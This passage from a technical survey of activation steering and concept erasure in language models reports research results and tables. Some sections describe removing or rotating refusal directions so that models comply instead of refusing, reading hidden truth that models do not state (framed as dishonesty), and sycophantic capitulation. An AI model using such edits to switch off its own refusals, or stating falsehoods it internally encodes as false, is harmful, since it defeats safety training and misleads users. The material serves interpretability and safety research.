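| GPT-J 6B | 5.5% | 9.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 6.7% | – | 57.1% |
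| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | – | 83.8% |

These accuracies are averages over six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation into French. Todd and colleagues counted only the items that a model could answer when shown ten examples, so the vector was bringing out an ability the model already had. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "The word X means" with an antonym of X 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% with it. The effect fell sharply when the vector was added in late layers, which suggests that it starts a computation for later layers to carry out rather than simply supplying the answer.

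One reason the plain average did so much worse is that hidden states share a large common component. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write each hidden state in a set of examples as

xᵢ = aᵢf + b + nᵢ

where f is the direction for the behaviour, aᵢ is how much of it this example contains, b is an offset that all texts share, and nᵢ is whatever else is particular to the example. Averaging removes most of nᵢ but leaves b. If fantasy stories averaged (50, 3) and sports stories (50, −3), the two averages would have a cosine similarity of 0.99, and adding either one would mostly add the shared 50. Mean-centring subtracts the average over general text, here (50, 0), which leaves (0, 3) and (0, −3).

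This is close to what happened in GPT-2 XL. Without centring, the vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports all promoted the same five words, including "unthinkable" and "enormous". After centring, the fantasy vector promoted "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical", and the sports vector promoted "victorious" and "triumph". On the six tasks from the function-vector study, centring raised the accuracy of the plain average in GPT-J from 29.2% to 45.7% at layer 15, though it didn't help at every layer. (The 9.5% in the table above comes from layer 9.)

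Subtracting matched opposites also cancels the offset, so a vector made from contrast pairs doesn't need mean-centring. The correction is most useful when a behaviour has no obvious opposite, such as writing fantasy stories.

### Advantages over switching neurons off

Adding a vector, unlike zeroing, doesn't depend on which neurons are active on a token. It can therefore produce a behaviour the model wasn't showing, such as bringing up weddings or translating a word given without instructions. Zeroing neurons can do this only if they were suppressing the behaviour, as Eswar and colleagues found with refusal.

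Changing the sign of α also lets the same vector raise or lower a behaviour, as it did for corrigibility, without searching separately for neurons that promote the behaviour and neurons that suppress it.

The strength, α, is also adjustable. At the end of the network, if we ignore the rescaling step, adding αv changes the log-odds between two tokens by α v · (e₁ − e₂), where e₁ and e₂ are the tokens' vectors in the output matrix. Suppose v · (e₁ − e₂) = 0.5 and the first of two possible tokens starts at a probability of 10%. Its probability becomes 23% at α = 2, 45% at α = 4 and 1.5% at α = −4. When the edit is made earlier in the network, the layers that follow can turn this smooth change into a sudden one, as in the restaurant review that stayed the same until the strength passed 1.

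Steering has these advantages over zeroing neurons, but not over every neuron edit, because researchers can also scale a neuron's activation up or down. Scaling still moves the hidden state only along that neuron's write vector, whereas a steering vector can point in any direction.

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that plain addition takes no account of how much of the behaviour is already present. If two prompts have projections of 1 and 9 on a refusal direction, adding 5 gives 6 and 14. The model may already have been refusing the second prompt, and the extra push may only damage the text. Directional ablation would instead bring both projections to zero.

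### Which activations to build the vector from

A common way to build a vector for, say, an emoji-heavy style is to average the hidden states over text full of emojis. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, found that this is one of the worst sources. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of behaviour: mentioning a given thing such as coffee, adopting a style or persona, refusing, and giving nonsensical but readable answers. An answer counted as a success only if it showed the behaviour and remained readable. The average success rates were:

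| Text used to build the vector | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for the behaviour | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and an answer showing it | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best source for the direction was the last token of the prompt, where the text contained no example of the model performing the behaviour. Ye and colleagues explain that the model is about to produce the behaviour at this point, so the hidden state contains whatever will bring it about. After the answer, the hidden state may only record that the behaviour has occurred. The rates overstate what a user would get, because each comes from the best of many combinations of layer and strength. The prompt's last token still worked better than the average over the answer when Ye and colleagues chose these settings on separate questions.

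Simple tasks such as giving antonyms provided a cleaner test. A model asked for the opposite of "big" must work out "small" before writing it, and no longer needs to afterwards. Across 16 such tasks, vectors read just before the answer worked far better than vectors averaged over text that included the answer.

When the behaviour is a style, by contrast, the model is still performing it halfway through the answer, which may be why averaging over a prompt and its answer worked fairly well. When Ye and colleagues removed the "about to do it" direction from those averaged vectors, success fell from 0.521 to 0.305 in Gemma, 0.527 to 0.334 in Qwen and 0.231 to 0.149 in Llama.

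The answer-letter method may be consistent with this, even though it reads the hidden state after the model's choice is already in the text. Panickssery and colleagues observed that Llama usually goes on to justify the letter, so the letter may also come just before the behaviour that matters.

A hidden state taken just before a behaviour also contains a good deal that has nothing to do with it. One of Ye and colleagues' prompts asks for answers about dogs, gives examples, and ends with an unfinished reply: "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The last hidden state reflects dogs, but also stress, weekdays and the need for a noun. They therefore ran the model on the final question and unfinished reply alone, without the request or the examples, and subtracted the result. They call this tail subtraction. The success rates for vectors built by averaging were:

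| Model | No subtraction | Minus contrasting examples | Minus the matching tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.288 | 0.601 | 0.863 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.168 | 0.348 | 0.546 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.406 | 0.584 | 0.725 |

Like mean-centring, tail subtraction removes what all texts share, but it also removes what the particular question contributes. The size of the gains suggests that some apparent failures of steering come from a badly built vector, not from the lack of a usable direction.

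### Imitating the effect of a prompt

A prompt also changes behaviour by changing hidden states, so researchers can measure those changes and try to copy them. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) took answers that a model had written under an instruction, such as to be sycophantic, and ran the model over each answer with and without the instruction. The difference between the two hidden states at a token is the instruction's effect there. This effect was large on some tokens and close to zero on others, whereas ordinary activation addition changes the hidden state by the same amount at every token.

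They therefore let the strength depend on the hidden state:

h′ = h + α λ(h) v, where λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

If w · h + b is 2 on one token and −1 on the next, the edit adds 2αv to the first and nothing to the second. Training adjusts w, b and v to bring the steered hidden states as close as possible to the prompted ones. The method is less simple than a difference in means, since it needs training and a supply of answers for which prompting worked.

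Heyman and Vandeputte tested it on three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted each method's strength until its answers were about as coherent as prompted ones, and then scored how strongly the answers showed the trait:

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector, constant strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
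| Trained vector, strength set per token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, constant strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors, strength set per token, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Setting a separate strength for each token added 9 to 25 points when steering a single layer. When steering all layers, it made little difference and was slightly worse for the smaller Llama. Most of the improvement over a difference in means therefore came from training the vectors to imitate a prompt and from steering every layer. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers may redistribute the effect of steering of constant strength to the appropriate tokens.

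The method did less well on formatting instructions. Gemma 2 9B followed 85.7% of these when they were in the prompt and 71.9% with the best version of steering. Some instructions specify a number, such as how many sections to write, and the test used the same vector whatever the number was.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, imitated a different feature of prompts, which is that they come at the start yet affect everything that follows. An attention head's output is a weighted average, Σ aⱼuⱼ / Σ aⱼ, where uⱼ is the information it takes from token j and aⱼ is the weight it gives that token. Adding a prompt token p adds one term to each sum. Changing an existing token n has exactly the same effect if its new weight is aₙ + aₚ and its new information is the weighted average of uₙ and uₚ. For example, if n and p have weights of 1 and 3 and information values of 2 and 6, the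 changed token needs a weight of 4 and a value of (1 × 2 + 3 × 6) / 4 = 5.

Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, some vector added to the hidden state of the last prompt token achieves this match. The proof covers one layer and holds the other hidden states fixed, so it doesn't show that steering can replace a prompt in a whole model. The match also becomes less exact as the text continues and the model's hidden states move away from the one used to construct the vector.

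One set of experiments used existing steering vectors but stopped adding them early. Across four models and five tasks, steering for a short span from the last prompt token often kept much of the control that came from steering throughout, and did less damage to the model's general abilities. Sometimes steering at a single token was enough. The effect could also last through a long stretch of reasoning and change the format of the final answer. Later tokens can draw on the edited hidden state through attention, and once the first words of an answer have changed, the model continues from those words. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues similarly found that a vector added only at the first token recovered whole sentences almost perfectly.

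## Removing a direction compared with removing a neuron

Unlike activation addition, directional ablation removes only as much of a direction as the hidden state contains. It subtracts the hidden state's projection onto that direction:

h′ = h − (û · h)û

The new state's projection onto û is û · h − (û · h)(û · û), which is zero because û has length 1. Like zeroing a neuron, this edit has no adjustable strength, but it removes the state's entire component along û, regardless of which neurons and attention heads contributed to it.

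### Three edits to the same hidden state

Suppose that h = (3, 1, 2), the toxicity direction is û = (1, 0, 0), and one neuron has the write vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) and an activation of 2. The neuron has therefore contributed (1.2, 1.6, 0) to h. The edits compare as follows:

| Edit | Change in the hidden state | Result | Toxicity reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | (3, 1, 2) | 3 |
| Zero the neuron | −mᵢvᵢ = (−1.2, −1.6, 0) | (1.8, −0.6, 2) | 1.8 |
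| Add −2û | αv = (−2, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 2) | 1 |
| Remove the direction | −(û · h)û = (−3, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 2) | 0 |

Zeroing the neuron and adding −2û both move the hidden state by 2 units. Adding −2û lowers the toxicity reading by the full 2. Zeroing the neuron lowers it by only 1.2 and shifts the second coordinate by 1.6, enough to reverse its sign. If that coordinate tracked how formal the text is, zeroing the neuron would change formality more than toxicity. Directional ablation moves the state furthest, but it removes only the component along û.

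The neuron's side effect depends on which other neurons the edit includes. If a second neuron had the write vector (0.6, −0.8, 0) and an activation of 2, zeroing both neurons would give (0.6, 1, 2), because their effects on the second coordinate cancel. Ranking neurons one at a time by their alignment with û does not account for such cancellation.

If the neuron is inactive on the next token and the hidden state is (0.5, 1, 2), zeroing the neuron does nothing. Directional ablation subtracts 0.5û, bringing the reading to 0, while adding −2û overshoots to −1.5. Directional ablation can also backfire when the reading is negative. Setting a reading of −1 to zero raises it, just as zeroing a toxic neuron raises a negative activation.

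This example favours directional ablation because the other two coordinates are unrelated to toxicity. In a real model, a feature whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with û would lose its component along û and keep 80% of its length.

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) also describes a variant that subtracts twice the projection. This replaces the concept with its opposite instead of removing it, and gives (−3, 1, 2) in the example.

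### Several directions and many layers

If a behaviour varies along several perpendicular directions, researchers can subtract the projection onto each of them. When the directions overlap, this subtracts the shared part more than once. Take û₁ = (1, 0) and û₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which together cover the whole plane, so removing both should leave nothing. The state (1, 0) has projections of 1 and 0.6, and subtracting both leaves (−0.36, −0.48) instead of (0, 0). The general formula corrects for the overlap:

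h′ = h − Vᵀ(VVᵀ)⁻¹Vh

Each row of V is one direction, and no row may be a linear combination of the others. When V has a single row of unit length, the formula reduces to the earlier one.

Researchers usually apply directional ablation at many layers, because a later layer can write the removed component again. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives an example in Ouro, a model that passes the hidden state through the same layers several times. Removing one concept's direction during the second pass alone left all 42 answers unchanged, because later passes reconstructed that direction. Removing ten directions during the same pass left only 6 of the 42 unchanged.

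Part of a direction can remain even after every layer has been edited. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) measured the projection onto a direction while the edited model was writing. Blocking a single direction throughout the network reduced the projection to zero. Removing a separately fitted direction at each layer reduced it by only about 40%, because the removed directions did not match the measured one.

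### What concept erasure guarantees

Research on concept erasure uses projections to delete a property, such as gender, from a model's internal representations. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier to predict the property, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats both steps on what remains until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

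"Null It Out" reports a test of repeated direction removal on word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that represent single words. Each round trained a linear classifier to predict gender, then removed the direction it used. Before any removal, a linear classifier could perfectly separate words associated with men from words associated with women. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, about chance. A small neural network still reached 85.0%, so the vectors still contained gender information that linear classifiers couldn't detect.

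Removing so many directions can also delete a lot of unrelated information. According to *LEACE* (2023), 20 rounds of the iterative method removed 360 dimensions from BERT's hidden states, and a linear classifier could still partly read each word's part of speech. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, needed to remove only 17 dimensions.

LEACE relies on a theorem that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average hidden state. A linear classifier's average score for a class depends only on that class's average state, so when those averages are equal, its average scores are the same for every class. The usual training losses are convex, so spreading the scores around their average cannot lower the expected loss.

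For two classes, it is therefore enough to remove the difference in means, d. LEACE does so with the smallest possible average change to the hidden states. Its formula for two classes simplifies to:

h′ = h − [d · Σ⁻¹(h − μ) / (d · Σ⁻¹d)] d

Here μ is the mean of the hidden states and Σ is their covariance. The edit moves the state along the difference in means, but the distance depends on Σ⁻¹d, the direction that best separates the classes. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that plain directional ablation is the special case where μ is zero and the hidden states vary equally and independently in every direction.

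Real hidden states rarely meet those conditions. Plain ablation removes the whole projection, including the part that all texts share, whereas LEACE removes only the deviation from the average and so keeps the shared part. Keeping that part might have prevented the collapse that Haider and colleagues saw when they removed topic directions.

The model may still be able to use the property despite LEACE's guarantee, because later layers are nonlinear and could recover it, as the small neural network did with gender. The guarantee also applies only to a dataset as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender could be unreadable across all professions together but still readable among nurses.

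*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score may still rank examples from two classes correctly even when the classes have equal averages. Suppose nine in ten examples of one class score −1 and the tenth scores 9, while every example of the other class scores 0. Both classes average 0, yet a random example from the second class outscores a random one from the first 90% of the time.

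Researchers erase a property from a whole language model by fitting LEACE one layer at a time, using hidden states that already include the edits to earlier layers. *LEACE* tests this on part-of-speech information. Erasing this information raised LLaMA 7B's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. In Pythia 12B, the error rose from 0.62 to 3.20, worse than predicting each token from its overall frequency. An older erasure method raised LLaMA's error to 3.24, so the apparent importance of a property depends partly on how researchers remove it.

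### Why removing a probe's direction can mislead

Removing the direction that a probe uses does not guarantee that the layer loses the information the probe was reading. Jiang tested this in *Refit the Probe* (2026) on small models trained for tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After removing a probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the same layer. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's.

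A model may store the same information twice. If a hidden state is (y, y) and a probe uses only the first number, removing the probe's direction gives (0, y). A new probe can then read y from the second number. The difference in means points along (1, 1), so removing it deletes both copies. This is a good reason to use the difference in means for ablation, even when a probe separates the examples better.

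The number of directions removed can reverse the conclusion of an experiment. Jiang fine-tuned a pretrained Mamba model, which is not a transformer, to track whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones. Removing one probe direction lowered its accuracy by only 0.02%, which suggested that the model did not need the information. But removing directions until no linear probe could read the answer eliminated nearly all of its accuracy.

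### Effects on behaviour

Ali Jalal-Kamali's *From Behavior to Mechanism* (August 2026) tested directional ablation on a behaviour unrelated to the usual targets of refusal training. It compared how Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3.7-Max and Llama 3.3 70B respond to requests that mildly conflict with common values, such as writing a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. Claude asked a clarifying question instead of answering in response to 60 of the 100 requests, Llama in response to 42, and each of the other models in response to five or fewer.

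The ablation covered only Llama. Jalal-Kamali used half of the requests to compute the difference in means between those that led to a clarifying question and the rest. The next step was to remove that direction at all 80 layers and test the model on the other half. Jalal-Kamali then swapped the halves and repeated the test. The table shows how many of the 50 test requests led to a clarifying question:

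| Edit | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 23 |
| Fitted direction removed | 9 | 5 |
| Random direction removed | 19 | 23 |

Removing a random direction as a control changed the wording of 42 answers in the first test and 44 in the second, but barely affected the behaviour. The two fitted directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, which suggests that the result doesn't depend much on which requests were used to fit the direction.

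Subtracting the direction had a stronger effect than removing it. Without steering, Llama asked clarifying questions for 40% of requests. It asked none at strength −12 and asked them for 86% of requests at +12. A strength of 12 is roughly the length of a typical hidden state at the layer where Jalal-Kamali applied the direction. The result of a strong subtraction doesn't show that the model normally relies on the direction, because subtracting that much can push the model well past zero into the opposite behaviour. The ablation is better evidence that it does.

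Other behaviours have proved harder to remove. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied models that give a correct answer and then switch to a wrong one when the user objects. In Qwen2.5 7B, directional ablation lowered the rate of these switches from 17.8% to 13.0%. It had no clear effect in Qwen2.5 1.5B or Llama 3.1 8B.

Aamir and Bin Adil argue that ablation works only when the direction separates the two outcomes well. The direction in Qwen2.5 7B ranked a switch above a non-switch 78% of the time, compared with 71% in Llama and 63% in the smaller Qwen. Three models are too few to establish this pattern. The smaller Qwen's result is also compatible with anything from a fall of 5.9 percentage points to a rise of 2.1, which includes the effect in the larger Qwen. They used the weak direction in the smaller model as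 their negative control, which is less informative than a random direction in the same model would have been.

Ablation can also fail to change a model's behaviour because the model wasn't showing the targeted behaviour to begin with. Tagliabue and colleagues found a direction associated with pain in 25 models, and adding it led models to express worthlessness and failure. Removing it left responses to insults, rejection and other hostile messages essentially unchanged in 24 of the 25. They caution that the unmodified models mostly agreed with the user or stated that AI has no feelings, so there was no visible distress to reduce. Zeroing neurons that promote a behaviour would have the same limitation.

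### How many directions control refusal

Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal of harmful requests depends heavily on a single direction. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether this extends to other refusals. It compared refusals that come from safety training with those that come from an instruction to decline every request. The experiments added and removed one to five directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B.

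One direction provided nearly all the control over refusals that come from safety training, but even five were not enough to control instructed refusals. Removing those five had little effect in Llama and made Qwen's text less coherent. The safety directions also did little to suppress instructed refusals.

A single direction can be enough to control a behaviour, but other directions can work too. In Qwen, three methods of extracting a direction from the same data gave distinct directions that had similar control over safety refusals. Eswar and colleagues found something similar with neuron-level edits, producing refusal with two sets of weights that barely overlapped.

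The failure on instructed refusals may be partly due to how Wang and colleagues built those directions. They derived them from the hidden states at the end of finished answers, which Ye and colleagues found to be a poor source of steering vectors. Directions from a better source might give more control.

The refusal direction also varies with the reason for refusing. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, questions with missing information, and questions that treat the model as a person. The cosine similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Removing the safety direction left refusal rates of about 30% to 50% in the categories unrelated to safety.

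When Joad and colleagues added the directions instead, each one increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests together, in much the same way. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing details. Because adding many different directions can make a model refuse, similar results from addition don't show that two directions play the same role in the unedited model, which ablation tests more strictly.

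Joad and colleagues also found one direction whose removal reduced refusal across all their categories. This is hard to reconcile with the October study, in which five directions failed, although the two groups studied different kinds of non-safety refusal.

The same disagreement arises over wrongful refusals of harmless requests. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that hidden states vary along more dimensions during these refusals than during refusals of harmful requests, which suggests that removing one direction might not be enough to prevent them. But when Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, wrongful refusals fell almost to zero. Some of this variation may come from the topics of the requests, in which case an edit would not need to remove it.

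## Representation engineering: reading traits and choosing where to steer

The same direction can be used to measure a trait and to change it. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) built a research programme on this idea in *Representation Engineering*, taking directions rather than neurons or circuits as the basic unit of analysis. They drew on a dispute in neuroscience over whether to explain thought through connections between single cells or through patterns across populations of cells. They argued that the population view had explained complex behaviour better, and that tracing circuits takes a great deal of manual work.

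### Reading a trait from the hidden state

The reading method in representation engineering has three steps. The first is to choose texts and a task that bring out the trait. To read a concept such as happiness, researchers use a template to ask the model how much happiness each text contains. To read a behaviour such as honesty, they run the same question and answer through the model twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest.

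Researchers then record the model's hidden states. For a concept, they use the hidden state at the last token of the template, just before the model would answer. For a behaviour, they use the hidden states at every token of the answer, because the model has to keep up the behaviour throughout.

The last step is to apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences between paired hidden states. PCA finds the direction along which these differences vary most, called the "reading vector" v. A new text's score is v · h, where h is its hidden state.

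PCA subtracts the average before it measures variation, so it could discard what the differences share. Suppose four pairs give honest-minus-dishonest differences of (2, 1), (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, −1). Subtracting their average, (2, 0), leaves only the second coordinate, and PCA would return (0, 1), which is noise. Zou and colleagues therefore flip the sign of every other difference. The average is now zero, and PCA returns (1, 0). Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough, and the method needs labels only to pick a layer and decide which way the direction points.

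*Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency* proposed four tests of a direction: whether it predicts the trait, whether adding it changes behaviour, whether removing it lowers performance, and whether putting it back restores performance. The paper applied the first three tests to directions for how pleasant a situation is, using Llama 2 13B Chat. The direction from logistic regression classified situations best, but adding it hardly changed the model's text. The difference in means did best overall.

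### The honesty experiments

Their best-known results are on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows how often two Llama 2 Chat models picked the true answer:

| Method | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer, no steering | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Difference between two prompts added | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Reading vector added | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Trained adapter | 42.3% | 47.5% |
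| Contrast vector added | 47.9% | 54.0% |
| Answer picked by reading the hidden state | 55.0–58.9% | 49.6–54.2% |

The contrast vector is specific to each input. The model processes the question under a truthful and an untruthful instruction, and the edit adds the difference between the two hidden states. This takes more than three times as much computation as answering normally. Zou and colleagues trained the adapter, a small set of extra weights, to produce similar hidden states without the extra computation.

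Steering with a fixed reading vector, which takes the least computation of these edits to use, raised scores by only 3 to 7 points, although answers read from the model's hidden state were far more accurate than the ones it gave. Zou and colleagues concluded that models often encode the truth internally but state something else, which they call dishonesty. Part of the gap may come from the test format. The 70B model scored 29.9% when they took its most probable answer, 59.2% when they asked it to rate how truthful each answer was, and 66% to 70% when they read its hidden state.

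The honesty direction was also more than 90% accurate on new examples where the model had been told to be honest or dishonest. Zou and colleagues turned it into a lie detector by adding up scores over 20 middle layers, but for longer dialogues they gave only examples of it working. The detector responded both to lies and to passages where the model considered the consequences of lying. A similar indicator for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text, so such detectors may track a topic as well as an intention.

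### Choosing attention heads

Zou and colleagues edited the whole hidden state at chosen layers. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, edited only selected attention heads. They trained a separate probe on each head of LLaMA 7B to tell true answers to TruthfulQA questions from false ones. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3%. They kept the most accurate heads (48 of 1,024 in their preferred setting) and shifted each one's output x:

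x′ = x + ασθ

Here θ is the head's truthful direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along θ, and α is the size of the shift in standard deviations. Because each head passes its output through a fixed matrix into the hidden state, all the shifts in one layer add up to a constant vector. The method is therefore a form of activation addition in which the vector is built from chosen heads. Developers can store this vector in the model's weights, so it adds no computation when the model runs.

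The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by always saying "I have no comment". In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. The gain on multiple-choice questions was much smaller, from 27.8% to 31.9%. When each method could use only 5% of the questions, prompting did better than the edit. Putting example answers in the prompt raised LLaMA's score from 30.5% to 49.5%, while the edit raised it to 43.5% and using both raised it to 51.4%.

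Li and colleagues then varied the direction and the units they edited, choosing the best strength for each version:

| Edit to LLaMA 7B | Truthful × informative | Truthful | Prediction error on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 31.6% | 2.16 |
| Selected heads, random direction | 31.2% | 32.3% | 2.19 |
| Selected heads, probe direction | 34.8% | 36.3% | 2.21 |
| Selected heads, difference in means | 42.3% | 45.1% | 2.41 |
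| All heads | 35.4% | 37.1% | 2.19 |
| Selected single coordinates | 39.2% | 55.3% | 4.01 |

The method in the last row is the closest to choosing neurons one at a time. Li and colleagues trained one probe on the outputs of all heads together, then edited the individual coordinates with the largest weights, using the same number of coordinates as the selected heads contain. The answers were more often truthful but less informative, and the model became far worse at predicting ordinary text. Selecting whole heads worked better here, though the individual coordinates were attention head outputs, not MLP neurons.

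An accurate probe doesn't guarantee that the head influences the answer. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, measured that influence directly. They gave a model two prompts, such as "Talk in prose. What is time?" and the same question with "verse", and kept both answers. They then ran the prose prompt again, replaced one head's output with its output from the verse prompt, and computed:

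effect = log P(verse answer) − log P(prose answer)

A head with a large effect moves the model towards the whole verse answer, not just a single word. The researchers measured this effect for every head and steered the heads where it was largest. They tested inducing refusal, reducing sycophancy and writing in verse on three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. An answer counted as a success only if a judge model gave it top marks for the behaviour, relevance and fluency.

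| How they chose the heads | Success, three steering methods | Success, difference in means only |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing each head's output | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Gradient estimate of that effect | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Probe accuracy | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Random | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Zeroing each head | 0.26 | 0.41 |

These rates average over 120 combinations of strength and number of heads, many of which worked poorly, so the best settings did much better. Zeroing a head was a worse guide to which heads to steer than swapping in its output from the other prompt. One likely reason is that zeroing tests only whether the current answer depends on the head, while swapping shows whether the head can produce a different one.

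How much careful selection helps depends on the task. Steering a random 3% of heads reduced sycophancy in every test answer, and steering all heads at once sometimes worked as well as steering a chosen few. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also ran the tests in the table on the same 50 prompt pairs they used to choose the heads and build the vectors. On other datasets, the success rate was 10% to 30% for sycophancy, 40% to 80% for refusal and 20% to 80% for verse.

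### Steering only when needed

Adding a refusal vector to every prompt makes a model refuse harmless requests too. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) address this with a second direction, a condition vector c that separates, for example, harmful prompts from harmless ones. They measure how closely the hidden state aligns with c at one layer, and add the refusal vector at other layers only if the alignment falls on the harmful side of a threshold. Once the condition is met, steering continues for the rest of the answer.

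They tested the method on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had not used to build the vectors. The refusal rates were:

| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, before | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

The harmless prompts were everyday instructions, which are easy to tell apart from harmful ones. Requests that only look harmful would be a harder test of the switch.

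Developers can also combine conditions, so that a model refuses if a prompt contains hate speech or asks for a legal opinion. Reversing the comparison makes a model refuse everything except one topic, which could suit a health assistant. The reversal worked better for topics that differ clearly from other topics. Adding some refusals while removing others tended to weaken the added ones.

A switch is either on or off for the whole answer. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, instead give every token its own strength:

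h′ = (1 − g)h + g T(h)

T is any steering edit, and g is a number between 0 and 1 from a small classifier that estimates how much the token's activations resemble unwanted text. If T adds αv, the formula becomes h + gαv, so a token with g = 0.9 is pushed nine times as far as one with g = 0.1. Heyman and Vandeputte also set the strength per token, but they trained that strength to imitate a prompt. Here the classifier needs only 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences and works with an existing steering method.

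The comparison on toxicity kept side effects roughly equal. For each method, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues chose the settings that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%. The toxicity scores were:

| Model | Unsteered | Constant strength | On/off condition | Strength set per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 11.5% | 8.6% |
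| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 11.1% | 9.8% |

The per-token version of contrastive activation addition did best in all three models. Adding a condition does not always help, since the on/off version did much worse than constant steering in Gemma. In an example that used bananas as a harmless stand-in for toxicity, constant steering away from bananas turned a story about an old man in a forest into computer code. The gated version continued the story, even at twice the overall strength. If the classifier can't tell the two kinds of text apart, g stays near 0.5 and the method reduces to constant steering at about half strength.

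### Rotating or filtering the hidden state

Adding a vector changes the length of the hidden state as well as its direction. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, avoid this by rotating the hidden state. They choose a plane that contains the behaviour's direction b₁ and a perpendicular direction b₂, which they derive from how the behaviour's direction varies between layers. They then turn the part of the hidden state that lies in this plane, p, to a chosen angle θ:

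h′ = h − p + ‖p‖(cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂)

Suppose p = (3, 4), which has length 5. Turning it to 90 degrees gives (0, 5), which removes the behaviour's component but keeps the length, whereas directional ablation would give (0, 4). Turning it to 180 degrees gives (−5, 0), the opposite of the behaviour. The edit changes nothing outside the plane, but it overwrites both coordinates inside it, so any unrelated information along b₂ is also lost.

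In models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, rotating hidden states through a full circle in 10-degree steps moved the answers from refusal to compliance and back. The effect was weakest in Gemma 2 9B, and rotating in a random plane did little in five of the six models. Rotating every hidden state made the two 3B models incoherent over a wide range of angles. An adaptive version, which rotates only states with a positive projection on b₁, kept the text much more stable. It also preserved scores on most short benchmarks, although Qwen2.5 3B got worse between 160 and 280 degrees. A user still has to find a good angle, but a bad angle seems less likely to ruin the text than a bad steering strength.

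Conceptors replace the single direction with a soft filter. Herbert Jaeger developed them for recurrent neural networks, and *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) brought them to language models. A conceptor is a matrix built from the correlations R between the coordinates of the hidden states for a concept:

C = R(R + cI)⁻¹

Along a direction where these states have a mean square of r, multiplying by C keeps the fraction r / (r + c). With c = 1, a direction with r = 9 keeps 90% of its size and one with r = 0.25 keeps 20%. A conceptor can therefore represent a concept that covers several directions to different degrees, whereas an ordinary projection either keeps a direction in full or removes it. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) also combines conceptors with Boolean operations, so that one edit can express "this concept and not that one".

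### Persona vectors

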